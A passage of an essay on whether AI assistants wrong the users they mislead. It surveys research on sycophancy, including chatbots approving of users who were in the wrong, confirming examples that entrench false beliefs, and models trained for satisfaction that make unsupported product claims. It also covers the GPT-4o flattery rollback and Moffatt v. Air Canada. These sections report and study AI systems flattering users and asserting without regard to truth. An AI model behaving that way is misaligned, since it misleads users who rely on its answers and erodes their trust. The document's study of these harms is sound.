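| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row is the closest to the potluck, because the assistant has no grounds for either answer.

The model might have made false claims because training had made it worse at telling what was true. To check, Liang and colleagues devised a "Bullshit Index". They used multiple-choice questions to find out how probable the model rated each statement, then compared these ratings with what it told customers. The index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two, so it is near 0 if the claims closely follow the ratings and near 1 if they have little to do with them. Someone who sincerely repeats a mistake would score near 0, and so would a consistent liar, whose claims are the reverse of his beliefs. After training,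 the index rose by 0.285. The model had mainly stopped basing its claims on the facts, rather than lost track of them.

This resembles version 2 of the potluck, where the woman doesn't care whether her answer is true, more than version 3, where she sincerely assumes it is. The comparison is loose, because the multiple-choice ratings are also outputs of the model and may not amount to beliefs. The experiment shows what training for satisfaction can do, but because the models were small and are now old, it doesn't show how often today's assistants make such claims.

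### Advice about quarrels

Excessive agreement is harder to detect when a user wants personal advice, because there may be no right answer to look up. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or were planning to do. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Cheng and colleagues used three sets of prompts:

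- **General advice.** On 3,027 questions, human advisers approved in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher on average.
- **Disputes.** The models approved in 51% of 2,000 cases from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had voted that every one of these people was.
- **Harmful conduct.** The models approved in 47% of cases when 6,560 statements described such things as deceiving an employer or forging a signature.

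The Decoder recounts one of the disputes, in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. In the top human reply, the commenter explained that visitors to such a park are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

The article says that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", but this appears to be a gap in percentage points. The rates for general advice and harmful conduct also leave out responses that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. The human answers came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, according to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). People who ask their friends may hear much more approval than these sources gave.

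Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI model over eight rounds. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they were and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the effect of approval compared with disapproval.

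| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, adviser described as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three. Half a point on a seven-point scale is a small change for one person, but could matter if millions of people take their quarrels to an assistant. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, about 75% of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval.

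A friendlier tone did not significantly change these judgements. Participants who thought the advice came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

Participants also rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and those who had received them were about 13% more willing to come back. Trust in the adviser's competence and integrity rose by 6 to 9%. Some participants called an approving model "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed their own view. A developer who trains on ratings or counts returning users will therefore tend to reward approval.

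The experiments' main weakness is the lack of a neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues compared only approving replies with critical ones, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from critical replies making people doubt themselves, rather than from approving replies making them surer. This matters less for the imagined disputes, because the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. It matters more in the live chat, where nobody had heard the other side and some participants may have been right not to apologise.

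If a user was in the wrong, he comes away with unwarranted confidence, which is an epistemic harm. Like the guest's allergic sister, the friend he quarrelled with didn't ask the question, but she may lose more than he does because she never gets her apology.

### Growing surer without getting closer to the truth

Batista and Griffiths explain how an assistant's agreement can mislead even a perfectly rational user, one free of vanity and wishful thinking. It is enough that the assistant chooses examples to fit what the user already thinks and that he takes them as a fair sample of the facts.

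In an invented example, a user is trying to guess a rule about sets of three numbers. He thinks it equally likely that the rule is narrow and fits only 10 sets, or broad and fits 1,000 sets, including those 10. He suggests the narrow rule, and the assistant shows him a set that fits it. He assumes the assistant picked this set at random from those the true rule allows, which would have a 1 in 10 chance of producing it under the narrow rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the broad one. He concludes that the narrow rule is 100 times as likely as the broad one, and his confidence in it rises from 50% to 99%. But the assistant would have shown him a set that fits the narrow rule whichever rule was true, so he has learned nothing about which one is true, and more examples of this kind will make him even more confident.

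Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such users, belief in each rule stays where it started. In the example, half the users suggest the narrow rule and become almost certain of it, while nearly all the others see a set that contradicts it. Average confidence in each rule is still 50%, although almost everyone is now sure of one or the other. A random set allowed by the broad rule would nearly always have shown the narrow rule to be false.

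They tested the idea on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Everyone saw the numbers 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them a new set of numbers, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The true rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to think of a narrower one, such as numbers that go up by two.

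| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To conflict with the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

In a further group, the chatbot had instructions to praise participants but none about choosing numbers, and 11.8% found the rule.

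The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sets found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. Most of them still got it wrong, but they were far less confident, which also helps because people who know they haven't found the answer can keep looking.

These results call for caution, partly because the fivefold difference comes from a comparison that Batista and Griffiths hadn't planned. The planned comparison between confirming and conflicting examples showed a clear difference in confidence, but the difference in how many people found the rule could be due to chance. More people also dropped out of the random group than out of the others. And someone solving a number puzzle for about a dollar may think less hard than someone deciding whether to leave a marriage.

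### Misleading with accurate sentences

The confirming chatbot showed only even numbers, so every example fitted the true rule. Someone checking its messages one at a time would have found nothing false. The fault was in which examples it chose, as in what Saul calls negligent misleading.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, call a response sycophantic if it shifts towards a belief, preference or self-image that the user has revealed, and the shift makes it less reliable as a guide to the truth. The response need not contain a factual error. It might, for instance, accept a doubtful premise or leave out a relevant alternative.

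A user might write that she is excited about putting her savings into a friend's café and ask what to consider. The assistant replies that the neighbourhood is growing, that her friend has years of experience and that many people find it rewarding to back a business they believe in. All of this may be true, but if her enthusiasm led the assistant to leave out the risk of losing her savings, the reply counts as sycophantic under Li and colleagues' test. The same sentences would have been fine if she had asked for help with a speech for the café's opening night.

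Li and colleagues grade severity by how far a response falls short as a guide to the truth and by what is at stake, so an omission about someone's savings counts as worse than a similar one about her poetry. It is hard to decide what a good answer would have included, since people can reasonably disagree about how many warnings a user needs. They have so far tried their scheme on only 48 items.

*Machine Bullshit* has some evidence that accurate sentences can harm users. Liang and colleagues estimated how much different kinds of misleading talk reduced the value of what shoppers chose. After training for satisfaction, the estimated harm from true but misleading statements rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, making them the most harmful kind, while the harm from unsupported claims hardly changed. These figures rely on labels from an AI judge, however, and when Liang and colleagues asked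 people to spot the same kinds of talk, those people agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict.

Accurate, kind sentences can also mislead as they accumulate. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that the harm in the worst reported cases came from a pattern of exchanges rather than any defective sentence. The same sympathetic reply may console one user and strengthen another's delusion. They doubt that removing warm language would help much, because an assistant with a cooler tone could do the same harm if it were always available and always accepted the user's account. Their article makes an ethical argument without new data, but Cheng and colleagues' finding about tone supports it.

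### Current rates of error and flattery

Cheng and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-4o, one update of which was so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it in 2025. Developers have released several newer models since those tests, and they now publish their own measurements in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a hallucination rate of 4.2%, down from 12.2%, according to The Next Web (2026). Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found far fewer important omissions in that model's answers than in those of earlier models. By Anthropic's measurements, it was much less sycophantic than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 and much less likely to encourage users' delusions.

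Error rates depend heavily on what the tester counts. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on a factual test in several languages, the model answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly and responded "unsure" to 55.2%. If it got all the others right, it answered 44.8% of the questions, and about 27% of those answers were wrong. For a user who received a definite answer, the 27% matters more than the 12.1%. On another test, the model rejected false premises in users' questions 80% of the time, so it presumably let about one in five pass.

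None of these figures measures how often an assistant misleads people in ordinary use. The companies chose the questions and graded their own products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. The same is surely true of tests of factual accuracy. A low error rate can make the remaining errors more dangerous, since a user who has had nineteen good answers is unlikely to check the twentieth.

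### Does the harm last?

The experiments on users measured effects within a single session. Participants who discussed their own quarrels reported what they intended to do, and many may have apologised a week later, after calming down. Those who finished the number puzzle believing a false rule lost nothing by it.

Repeated use could mislead users further, because those who like approval return for more of it and may start each conversation from the conclusions of the last. But they might also get used to an assistant's praise and discount it. Neither the experiments nor the developers' figures show which is more common.

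The harm also depends on what people would have done without the assistant. A flattering chatbot leaves someone worse off if they would otherwise have asked a sensible sister, but perhaps not if they would have brooded alone. Xu and colleagues cite research in which companion chatbots gave isolated people support and, in some cases, eased suicidal thoughts. To measure lasting harm, researchers would have to assign people to more and less agreeable assistants for months, then ask the users, their friends and their families how the users' quarrels had turned out.

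## Can an AI assistant itself wrong the person it misleads?

Suppose the chatbot in the restaurant answers that the curry contains no peanut oil, and the guest eats it and falls ill. He later types, "You told me it was safe," and the chatbot replies that he is right, that it should have checked and that it is very sorry. If the woman at the potluck had written that reply, she would have been admitting that she broke a duty to him.

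The chatbot's message can mean the same only if the chatbot can owe him something. Whether it asserted anything is a separate question. A four-year-old who says there are no nuts in the curry makes an assertion, but hardly anyone would say that she wronged a guest who believed her. And Harris's roofing contractor owed care to the people in the street without saying anything to them.

### Does a chatbot assert anything?

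Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, make a good case that chatbots make assertions. Developers train them to be informative, and people use them because they often are. Nobody minds false sentences in a short story that a user requested, but the same sentences in reply to a factual question count as hallucinations. This distinction makes sense only if the chatbot presents some sentences as fact and not others. Like people, chatbots also usually defend a claim when a user challenges it and withdraw it when the user shows that it is wrong.

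The traditional objection is that a speaker needs certain mental states. On Grice's account, she must intend the hearer to believe something, partly because he recognises that she intends it. Many philosophers add that she must at least be capable of believing what she says. If ants happened to spell out "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand, to use Williams and Bayne's example, they would not have told anyone anything about Chad.

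Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that a chatbot's sentences would need certain intentions behind them even to have a literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. On this view, the chatbot's "no" is much like the ants' sentence. But while it would be foolish for a guest to trust the ants, it may be sensible for him to trust the chatbot, because people built it to answer questions. So even if its words mean nothing, he may have a complaint against somebody.

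Some evidence suggests that language models have states resembling beliefs. Williams and Bayne describe an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark found that patterns of activity inside two Llama models tracked whether a statement was true. When Marks and Tegmark shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false. Williams and Bayne found weaker evidence that models understand other people's minds, because the models' reasoning about what someone else believed was brittle. All of this evidence concerns models from 2024 or earlier.

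Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, propose a test that doesn't begin with belief. First, the system's outputs must have a descriptive function, which roughly means that their job is to be true or informative. A model fresh from pretraining fails, because its job is only to continue text plausibly, but a model that developers have fine-tuned for correctness may pass. Second, the people who deal with the system must be able to sanction it. As Williams and Bayne explain, this involves three conditions:

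- hearers keep track of how credible the speaker is;
- the speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do;
- losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users keep track of which chatbots are reliable, and training on human ratings arguably makes a model sensitive to their judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn think that chatbots fail the third condition. They compare a chatbot to a thermometer with a complaints button, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press the button. The thermometer meets the first two conditions, but nobody would say that it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it. A loss of credibility would probably be bad for a system only if the system were conscious or cared about something, and Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that this is true of current chatbots.

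One might object that a stranger on a train who will never see you again loses nothing by giving you a false answer, yet his answer is certainly an assertion. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that he is still the kind of being that people can sanction, even if nobody will. This reply is fair, but it means their account depends mostly on the speaker having interests and much less on reputation.

Williams and Bayne prefer an intermediate category, which they call proto-assertion. If a toddler answers "zoo!" when a parent asks what she did today, it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. They think chatbots produce proto-assertions too, although a chatbot has a different mix of abilities from a toddler. In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili similarly argues that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain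 why people are inclined both to call them assertions and to deny that they are.

This is probably the best response to the disagreement, but the guest needs to know which features of assertion his complaint depends on. A chatbot can mislead him just by presenting something as true. Assurance theories require the speaker to accept responsibility to him for the truth of what it says, which is much harder to do only partly.

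### Testimony from an airport loudspeaker

Some philosophers prefer a separate name for machine speech. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, point out that passengers learn their gate number equally well from an airport employee and from a computer that uses the same words over the same loudspeaker. They call the computer's announcement quasi-testimony. A machine produces quasi-testimony when it is designed so that its words sufficiently resemble human testimony and conform to a similar norm. Freiman and Miller presumably mean that the norm applies to the output, whether or not the output meets it, because they count the time stamp on a photograph even though it may be wrong. If the output had to meet the norm, a badly grounded answer would not be quasi-testimony.

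They also describe an attitude they call quasi-trust. Someone who quasi-trusts a machine thinks it is *supposed* to get things right, and doesn't merely predict that it will. A passenger, for example, may be indignant when a lift stops a foot above the floor, without thinking that the lift owed him a level exit. The guest's feeling that the chatbot should have warned him can be entirely justified in the same way.

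Freiman and Miller list four differences between machines and human testifiers: machines don't joke, can't leave their script, lack moral worth, and make errors that any person would notice, as when a card company's computer charged a man 81 billion dollars for a tank of petrol. Today's assistants joke and change the subject easily, and most would probably question the petrol charge. Moral worth is still a plausible difference, but it concerns what others owe the machine. It doesn't settle whether the machine owes anything to others, since a newborn baby has moral worth but no obligations.

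### Speaking for a company

The assertion may belong to someone else, as Nickel suggested in 2013. In his example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for the request. Williams and Bayne doubt that this fits a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody has the father's role. No one at the developer wrote, approved or saw the answer about the curry.

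The idea is more plausible if an organisation has endorsed the outputs in advance. Green and Michel's example is a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. A restaurant that puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about the menu is in a similar position, and courts have begun to treat businesses accordingly. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany rejected a medical practice's defence that the chatbot on its website was a third party. This doesn't settle who made the assertion, however, because someone can be liable for an act they didn't perform, as a dog's owner may be for a bite.

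Butlin and Viebahn raise a further difficulty by comparing chatbots to spokeswomen. A spokeswoman who reads out a prepared statement only passes on her employer's assertion. If she answers questions freely, she makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, and people can criticise her for getting it wrong. A chatbot composes its answers, so it does more than pass on an assertion. But to resemble a spokeswoman who answers freely, it would need the abilities that are in dispute.

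Sanford Goldberg, as reported by Freiman and Miller, distinguishes assuring someone that an instrument is reliable from assuring them that a particular reading is true. When Sam takes his daughter's temperature, the makers of the thermometer may have assured him that it is generally reliable, but they haven't assured him that her temperature is 38.2°C. Likewise, a company can vouch for its assistant without telling the guest anything about the curry. If people at the company carelessly exaggerate the assistant's reliability, they make an ordinary negligent assertion, and the guest can complain about that.

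Sparrow and Flenady's *The Testimony Gap* (2025) treats this kind of vouching as essential to assertion. It follows the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking responsibility for justifying it, and concludes that machines can't assert because they can't be responsible for anything. Brandom compares a person who says "that is red" with a parrot that reliably squawks the same words at red things. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, but the parrot hasn't committed itself to anything.

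Sparrow and Flenady go too far when they add that machine outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a human being vouches for them. A diner who has checked a hundred of a chatbot's answers and found them all correct has some reason to believe the next one. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that the diner is now vouching for it himself, but then vouching requires little more than having good evidence.

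### Is it bullshit?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, say that calling a chatbot's errors hallucinations is misleading, because the word suggests a system that tries to represent the world and sometimes misperceives it. On their account, ChatGPT's designers built it only to produce text that looks as if it aims at truth. They therefore regard its output as bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, whether true or false.

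Hicks and colleagues distinguish soft bullshit, which is speech or text produced without concern for its truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing. They are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit. They think it may produce hard bullshit too, but only if we can say that it has intentions, perhaps because of how people designed it.

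A thermometer has no concern for truth, but its readings aren't soft bullshit, because its makers cared about accuracy and built it so that the reading follows the temperature. By that standard, whether a chatbot produces bullshit depends on how its developer built it, and can vary between models. Many assistants can now search the web, quote a page, and say what they couldn't confirm. Answers produced this way depend considerably on the facts. The label "soft bullshit" fits much better in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, where a model trained for customer satisfaction claimed product features that it had no information about.

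Search doesn't remove the problem, though. Suppose the chatbot links to a recipe for the same curry, and the recipe contains no peanut oil. The recipe is real but comes from another restaurant, so it is poor evidence of what this kitchen uses. The link may still make the guest less likely to ask the cook.

Hard bullshit requires an intention to deceive. If that intention comes from the chatbot's design, it belongs to the designers, and they deceive the guest. If the designers honestly tried to make the chatbot accurate, perhaps nobody deceives the guest.

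### The polite liar

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that training on human approval teaches models to sound as if they know, because raters prefer complete, confident answers to hedged ones. In one of his examples, a user asks when a parcel will arrive, and the model answers that it should come within three to five business days, though it has no access to shipping data. In another, a model gives the current time in Tokyo to the minute, then apologises when the user points out that it has no access to the time. DeVilling judges models' answers by how they function for users, without crediting models with beliefs or intentions, and concludes that models systematically make assertions "without access to justification".

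DeVilling's examples depend on the model lacking information. If the developer connected the model to the courier's tracking system, or to a clock, similar answers could be well grounded. Even without such tools, a model has evidence of a sort in its training text, so it is no accident that models get the capital of France right. DeVilling also claims that human preferences encode nothing about truth, but raters notice some errors, and developers can reward correct answers directly. The paper offers illustrations and an argument but no new measurements, so it can't show how often current assistants behave this way.

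DeVilling's best point also applies to assistants with search. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when its internal confidence is 70%. Suppose it answers 50 questions at that level of confidence and gets 35 right. Its calibration is perfect, but if every reply reads "The answer is X", a user who believes them all is wrong 15 times without warning, because he can see only the model's words and not its confidence.

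DeVilling therefore proposes comparing the confidence that an answer expresses with the support that the evidence gives it:

Φ = expressed confidence / evidential support

A Φ near 1 is ideal, and a much higher value means the answer claims too much. If a flat "no" had a confidence of 0.9 and evidential support of 0.3, Φ would be 3. DeVilling admits that nobody yet knows how to measure evidential support well. He suggests, among other things, checking how much an answer overlaps with the sources the model retrieved. By that measure, an answer based on the other restaurant's recipe might get a nearly perfect score.

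A ratio of this kind can show that an answer was careless without showing that the assistant broke a duty. Similarly, an inspector can find that a bridge doesn't meet the building code without implying that the bridge broke a duty to the public.

### What does it take to owe someone a duty?

Something that owes a duty must presumably be able to act on it, which requires recognising the reasons behind it. The woman at the potluck can see that a guest's allergy is a reason to check. An assistant responds to reasons in one sense, since its answer may well become more cautious when a user mentions an allergy, but a smoke alarm responds to smoke in the same sense. To owe the guest care, the assistant would have to be able to treat *his claim to a careful answer* as a reason, even in situations its training didn't cover.

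Assistants can write sensible paragraphs about why a careless answer lets someone down. Whether they understand what they write is as uncertain as whether they have beliefs. Understanding may also come in degrees, as Williams and Bayne argue, and duties may too. Parents, for example, hold a child to the truth a little more each year, as she comes to see why it matters.

Sparrow and Flenady, who emphasise answerability, argue that we can hold something morally responsible only if we can conceive of it feeling remorse and deserving punishment, and of ourselves feeling remorse for blaming it unjustly. They say we distinguish remorse from mere annoyance at the consequences by looking at faces and listening to voices, which we can't do with something that resembles a filing cabinet. They acknowledge that this is controversial. One difficulty is that people can recognise remorse in a letter, though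 a letter does come from someone with a face.

Remorse and punishment have more to do with blame than with duty, and Rosen's example of the father who neglected his daughters' education suggests that someone can breach a duty without being to blame. A clearer case is a company, which owes its employees their wages although it can't feel remorse. It can owe them because its directors and managers can read a contract and act on it. But this doesn't help to show that the assistant has duties of its own. If people at a company must check the assistant's answers, compensate users and prevent the next mistake, it is simpler to say that the duties are the company's.

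The chatbot's apology has the same weakness. When the woman at the potluck says she should have checked, she implies she will check next time. The chatbot may produce the same words and then give the same wrong answer to the next diner who opens a new conversation. It can correct its answer to this guest, which helps, but a developer generally has to change how the model answers everyone else.

People can owe others something without caring about them, or callous people would have no duties. Caring isn't enough either, since a cat may be conscious and even fond of its owner but can't owe her a careful answer. So if a future assistant turned out to be conscious, Butlin and Viebahn would have less reason to deny that it makes assertions, but one would still have to show that it could understand what it owed a user. The evidence that current assistants can do this is weak.

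### An assistant that could have checked

Suppose the restaurant has given its chatbot access to the kitchen's ingredient list, but the chatbot answers from its training without opening the list. It seems to have been negligent in just the way the woman was in version 3.

Hart and Clarke would ask whether the assistant had the capacity to do better and a fair opportunity to use it. In a sense it had both, since it might have opened the list if the guest had used the word "allergy". Levy objects that whether a thought occurs to someone is partly a matter of chance. This applies almost literally to assistants, because they usually choose their words with some randomness, and the same question may lead to a check one time and not the next.

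But a smoke alarm with a working sensor also has a capacity it sometimes fails to use, and we just call it faulty. The capacities Hart has in mind include understanding what the law requires and deciding to comply. His account, like Clarke's, explains when we may blame someone on whom we can already make demands, but not whether we can make demands on an assistant.

On Arpaly's account, the important question is whether the lapse shows too little concern for the guest. We could only guess whether the woman would have checked for her boss, but an engineer can ask an assistant the same question a thousand times and vary who seems to be asking. Suppose the assistant opens the ingredient list in 90% of runs when the user writes like a doctor, but in only 40% when the user makes spelling mistakes. This would look like contempt in a waiter. It is certainly a bad pattern in an assistant, and someone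 ought to fix it, but it doesn't show too little concern for the guest if the assistant can't care about anyone.

If researchers found stable internal states that functioned in an assistant as concern does in people, Arpaly's account would be easier to apply than Hart's, because hers doesn't require that the agent chose to be careless or noticed what it was doing. Greenberg would require both the capacity and a lack of good will, so the case against the assistant would be harder to make on his view.

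### Wronged by it, through it, or only harmed

If assistants can't owe duties, the guest is the only moral agent in the conversation, but someone outside it may still have wronged him. Freiman and Miller mention call centres where callers hear an automatic message that they are third in line when they may not be, because the designers chose a number that would stop them hanging up. The designers deceive these callers even though nobody on the line does.

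The same wrong answer about the curry can therefore give the guest quite different complaints:

| What went wrong | Is the guest wronged? |
|---|---|
| The manager knew that the kitchen had switched to peanut oil but never updated the list | Yes, by the manager, through the chatbot |
| The list was wrong because of contamination that no reasonable inspection would have found | Probably not, though he is harmed |
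| The list was right and everyone had tested the chatbot carefully, but this once it didn't open the list | By the chatbot only if it can owe him care |

In the third and hardest case, the chatbot opened the list for each of 10,000 trial questions, and this is its first failure. Sparrow and Flenady worry that in such cases it may be unjust to hold people responsible for outputs they couldn't foresee. If the chatbot owes the guest nothing and the people behind it took enough care, he has been harmed but not wronged, just as if the oil had been contaminated. This conclusion is uncomfortable but not absurd, since people already accept it when a well-made, well-maintained brake fails.

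The developer couldn't predict this particular answer, but it may have known that a small share of answers would be wrong. The woman in version 3, by contrast, never noticed that she was taking a risk.

People who pass on a chatbot's answer can wrong others too. If a waiter reads a chatbot's "no peanut oil" off a tablet and announces it as fact, he has made that claim to the guest himself. Sparrow and Flenady think someone who says "the machine said so" doesn't justify what he vouched for, and at most asks to be excused. The waiter could have told the guest that this was the chatbot's answer and that he hadn't asked the kitchen.

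## What do the companies behind an assistant owe its users?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. People at the company had chosen how to train the model, how to test it and when to release it, though they hadn't chosen any of the flattering replies. They can owe users care in making those decisions even if the assistant itself owes users nothing.

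### What OpenAI changed and what it tested

Within days, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

During post-training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures, called reward signals, and adjusts the model towards answers that score well overall. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Other changes involved the model's memory of users and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

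Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 for quality and 4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the total and approval for the rest, the frank answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6. If quality counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4.

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check before release | Result |
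|---|---|
| Standard tests of such things as maths, coding and personality | Generally good |
| A trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | Some worried about its tone and style, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| A test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

OpenAI's safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. It also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress rather than to decide whether a model was fit for release.

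The company went ahead despite its testers' unease because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The users' approval was poor evidence that the assistant wasn't flattering them, since people tend to like being flattered.

### Was the release negligent?

ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, and OpenAI already tested its models on questions about suicide and health, so it knew that some users would bring ChatGPT serious problems and might act on its replies. That knowledge gives users a better basis for a claim on the company than OpenAI's statement that interpreting user feedback correctly was ultimately its responsibility. A company can call something its responsibility without owing it to anyone in particular, and OpenAI might have said the same to its shareholders.

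Harris's roofing contractor owes a duty of care without giving an assurance, and a company that alters a product used by 500 million people is in a similar position. So it isn't enough for OpenAI to object that it never gave any user an assurance about his marriage or his business plan. OpenAI also released the update without announcing it, because it expected the difference to be subtle. Users who had learned from experience how far to trust ChatGPT were now relying on a version they had no experience of.

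The risk was foreseeable. OpenAI says it had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Sharma and colleagues had documented the problem in 2023. But OpenAI apparently didn't foresee how sycophantic this particular combination of changes would make the model.

OpenAI could have delayed the update or tested it for sycophancy. Hand's formula doesn't clearly favour delay. Suppose one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million users loses 10,000 dollars in a week because it encouraged a foolish decision. The total loss is 5 million dollars. But if the update's other improvements were worth one cent a week to each user, a week's delay would have cost users the same amount. A test would have cost far less, and OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process as soon as it had withdrawn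 the update. Its decision to override a few uneasy testers is therefore easier to defend than its failure to test for a risk it had already discussed.

Harm is the hardest part to establish. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. Someone with a real eating disorder could have received the same reply. But a man who left his job that weekend would have trouble showing that he would otherwise have stayed. ChatGPT has so many users that the update quite likely harmed somebody, though perhaps nobody could prove it. On Bowen's view of risk, unharmed users may have a complaint too.

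### Does a known error rate make the fault reckless?

OpenAI says it did not know that the update was sycophantic. Its testers' unease put it in roughly the position of Robichaud's driver with the unchecked brake lights, which is closer to negligence than to recklessness. If a test had shown the sycophancy and OpenAI had released the model anyway, the company would have been reckless unless it had a very good reason.

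Factual errors are different, because developers measure them in advance. If an assistant answers 100 million factual questions a week and gets 1% of them wrong, its developer is practically certain that it will give a million false answers a week. In the *Model Penal Code*'s terms, the developer causes them knowingly, which is worse than causing them recklessly. But a hospital that performs 10,000 operations a year, each with a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, can be almost as certain that some patients will die, and few people would call its surgeons even reckless. The surgeons reduce the risk where they can and tell patients about it, and the patients have good reason to accept it.

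A developer isn't reckless just because it knows its assistant's error rate. Whether the risk is justified depends partly on details that an average error rate hides. Suppose the assistant gets almost every capital city right but one in five questions about restaurant ingredients wrong. If the developer knows this and lets the assistant answer both in the same flat tone, it is reckless towards people with allergies. It may also be reckless to leave out an inexpensive remedy for errors merely because the remedy would lower the model's score on a popular test. The recklessness lies in releasing the product that way, since nobody at the developer asserted anything about the ingredients.

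### An airline and its chatbot

A deployer often has less excuse than a developer, because it can check the answers against its own records. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of their ticket's issue date, but the airline did not allow applications after travel. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page with the correct rule.

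Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the reduction within a week and spent months exchanging emails with Air Canada. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

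Moffatt had to prove five things for negligent misrepresentation, the Canadian counterpart of the claim that the House of Lords recognised in *Hedley Byrne*:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
- Moffatt suffered a loss as a result.

Rivers based the duty on the commercial relationship between the airline and its customer. He thought Moffatt's reliance was reasonable because customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another, and nothing showed that the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot.

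Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, roughly what Air Canada would have refunded if the chatbot had been right. Interest and fees brought the total to 812.02 dollars. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to 1,640.36 dollars, but Rivers used a total of 1,630.36, so he seems to have awarded Moffatt ten dollars too little.)

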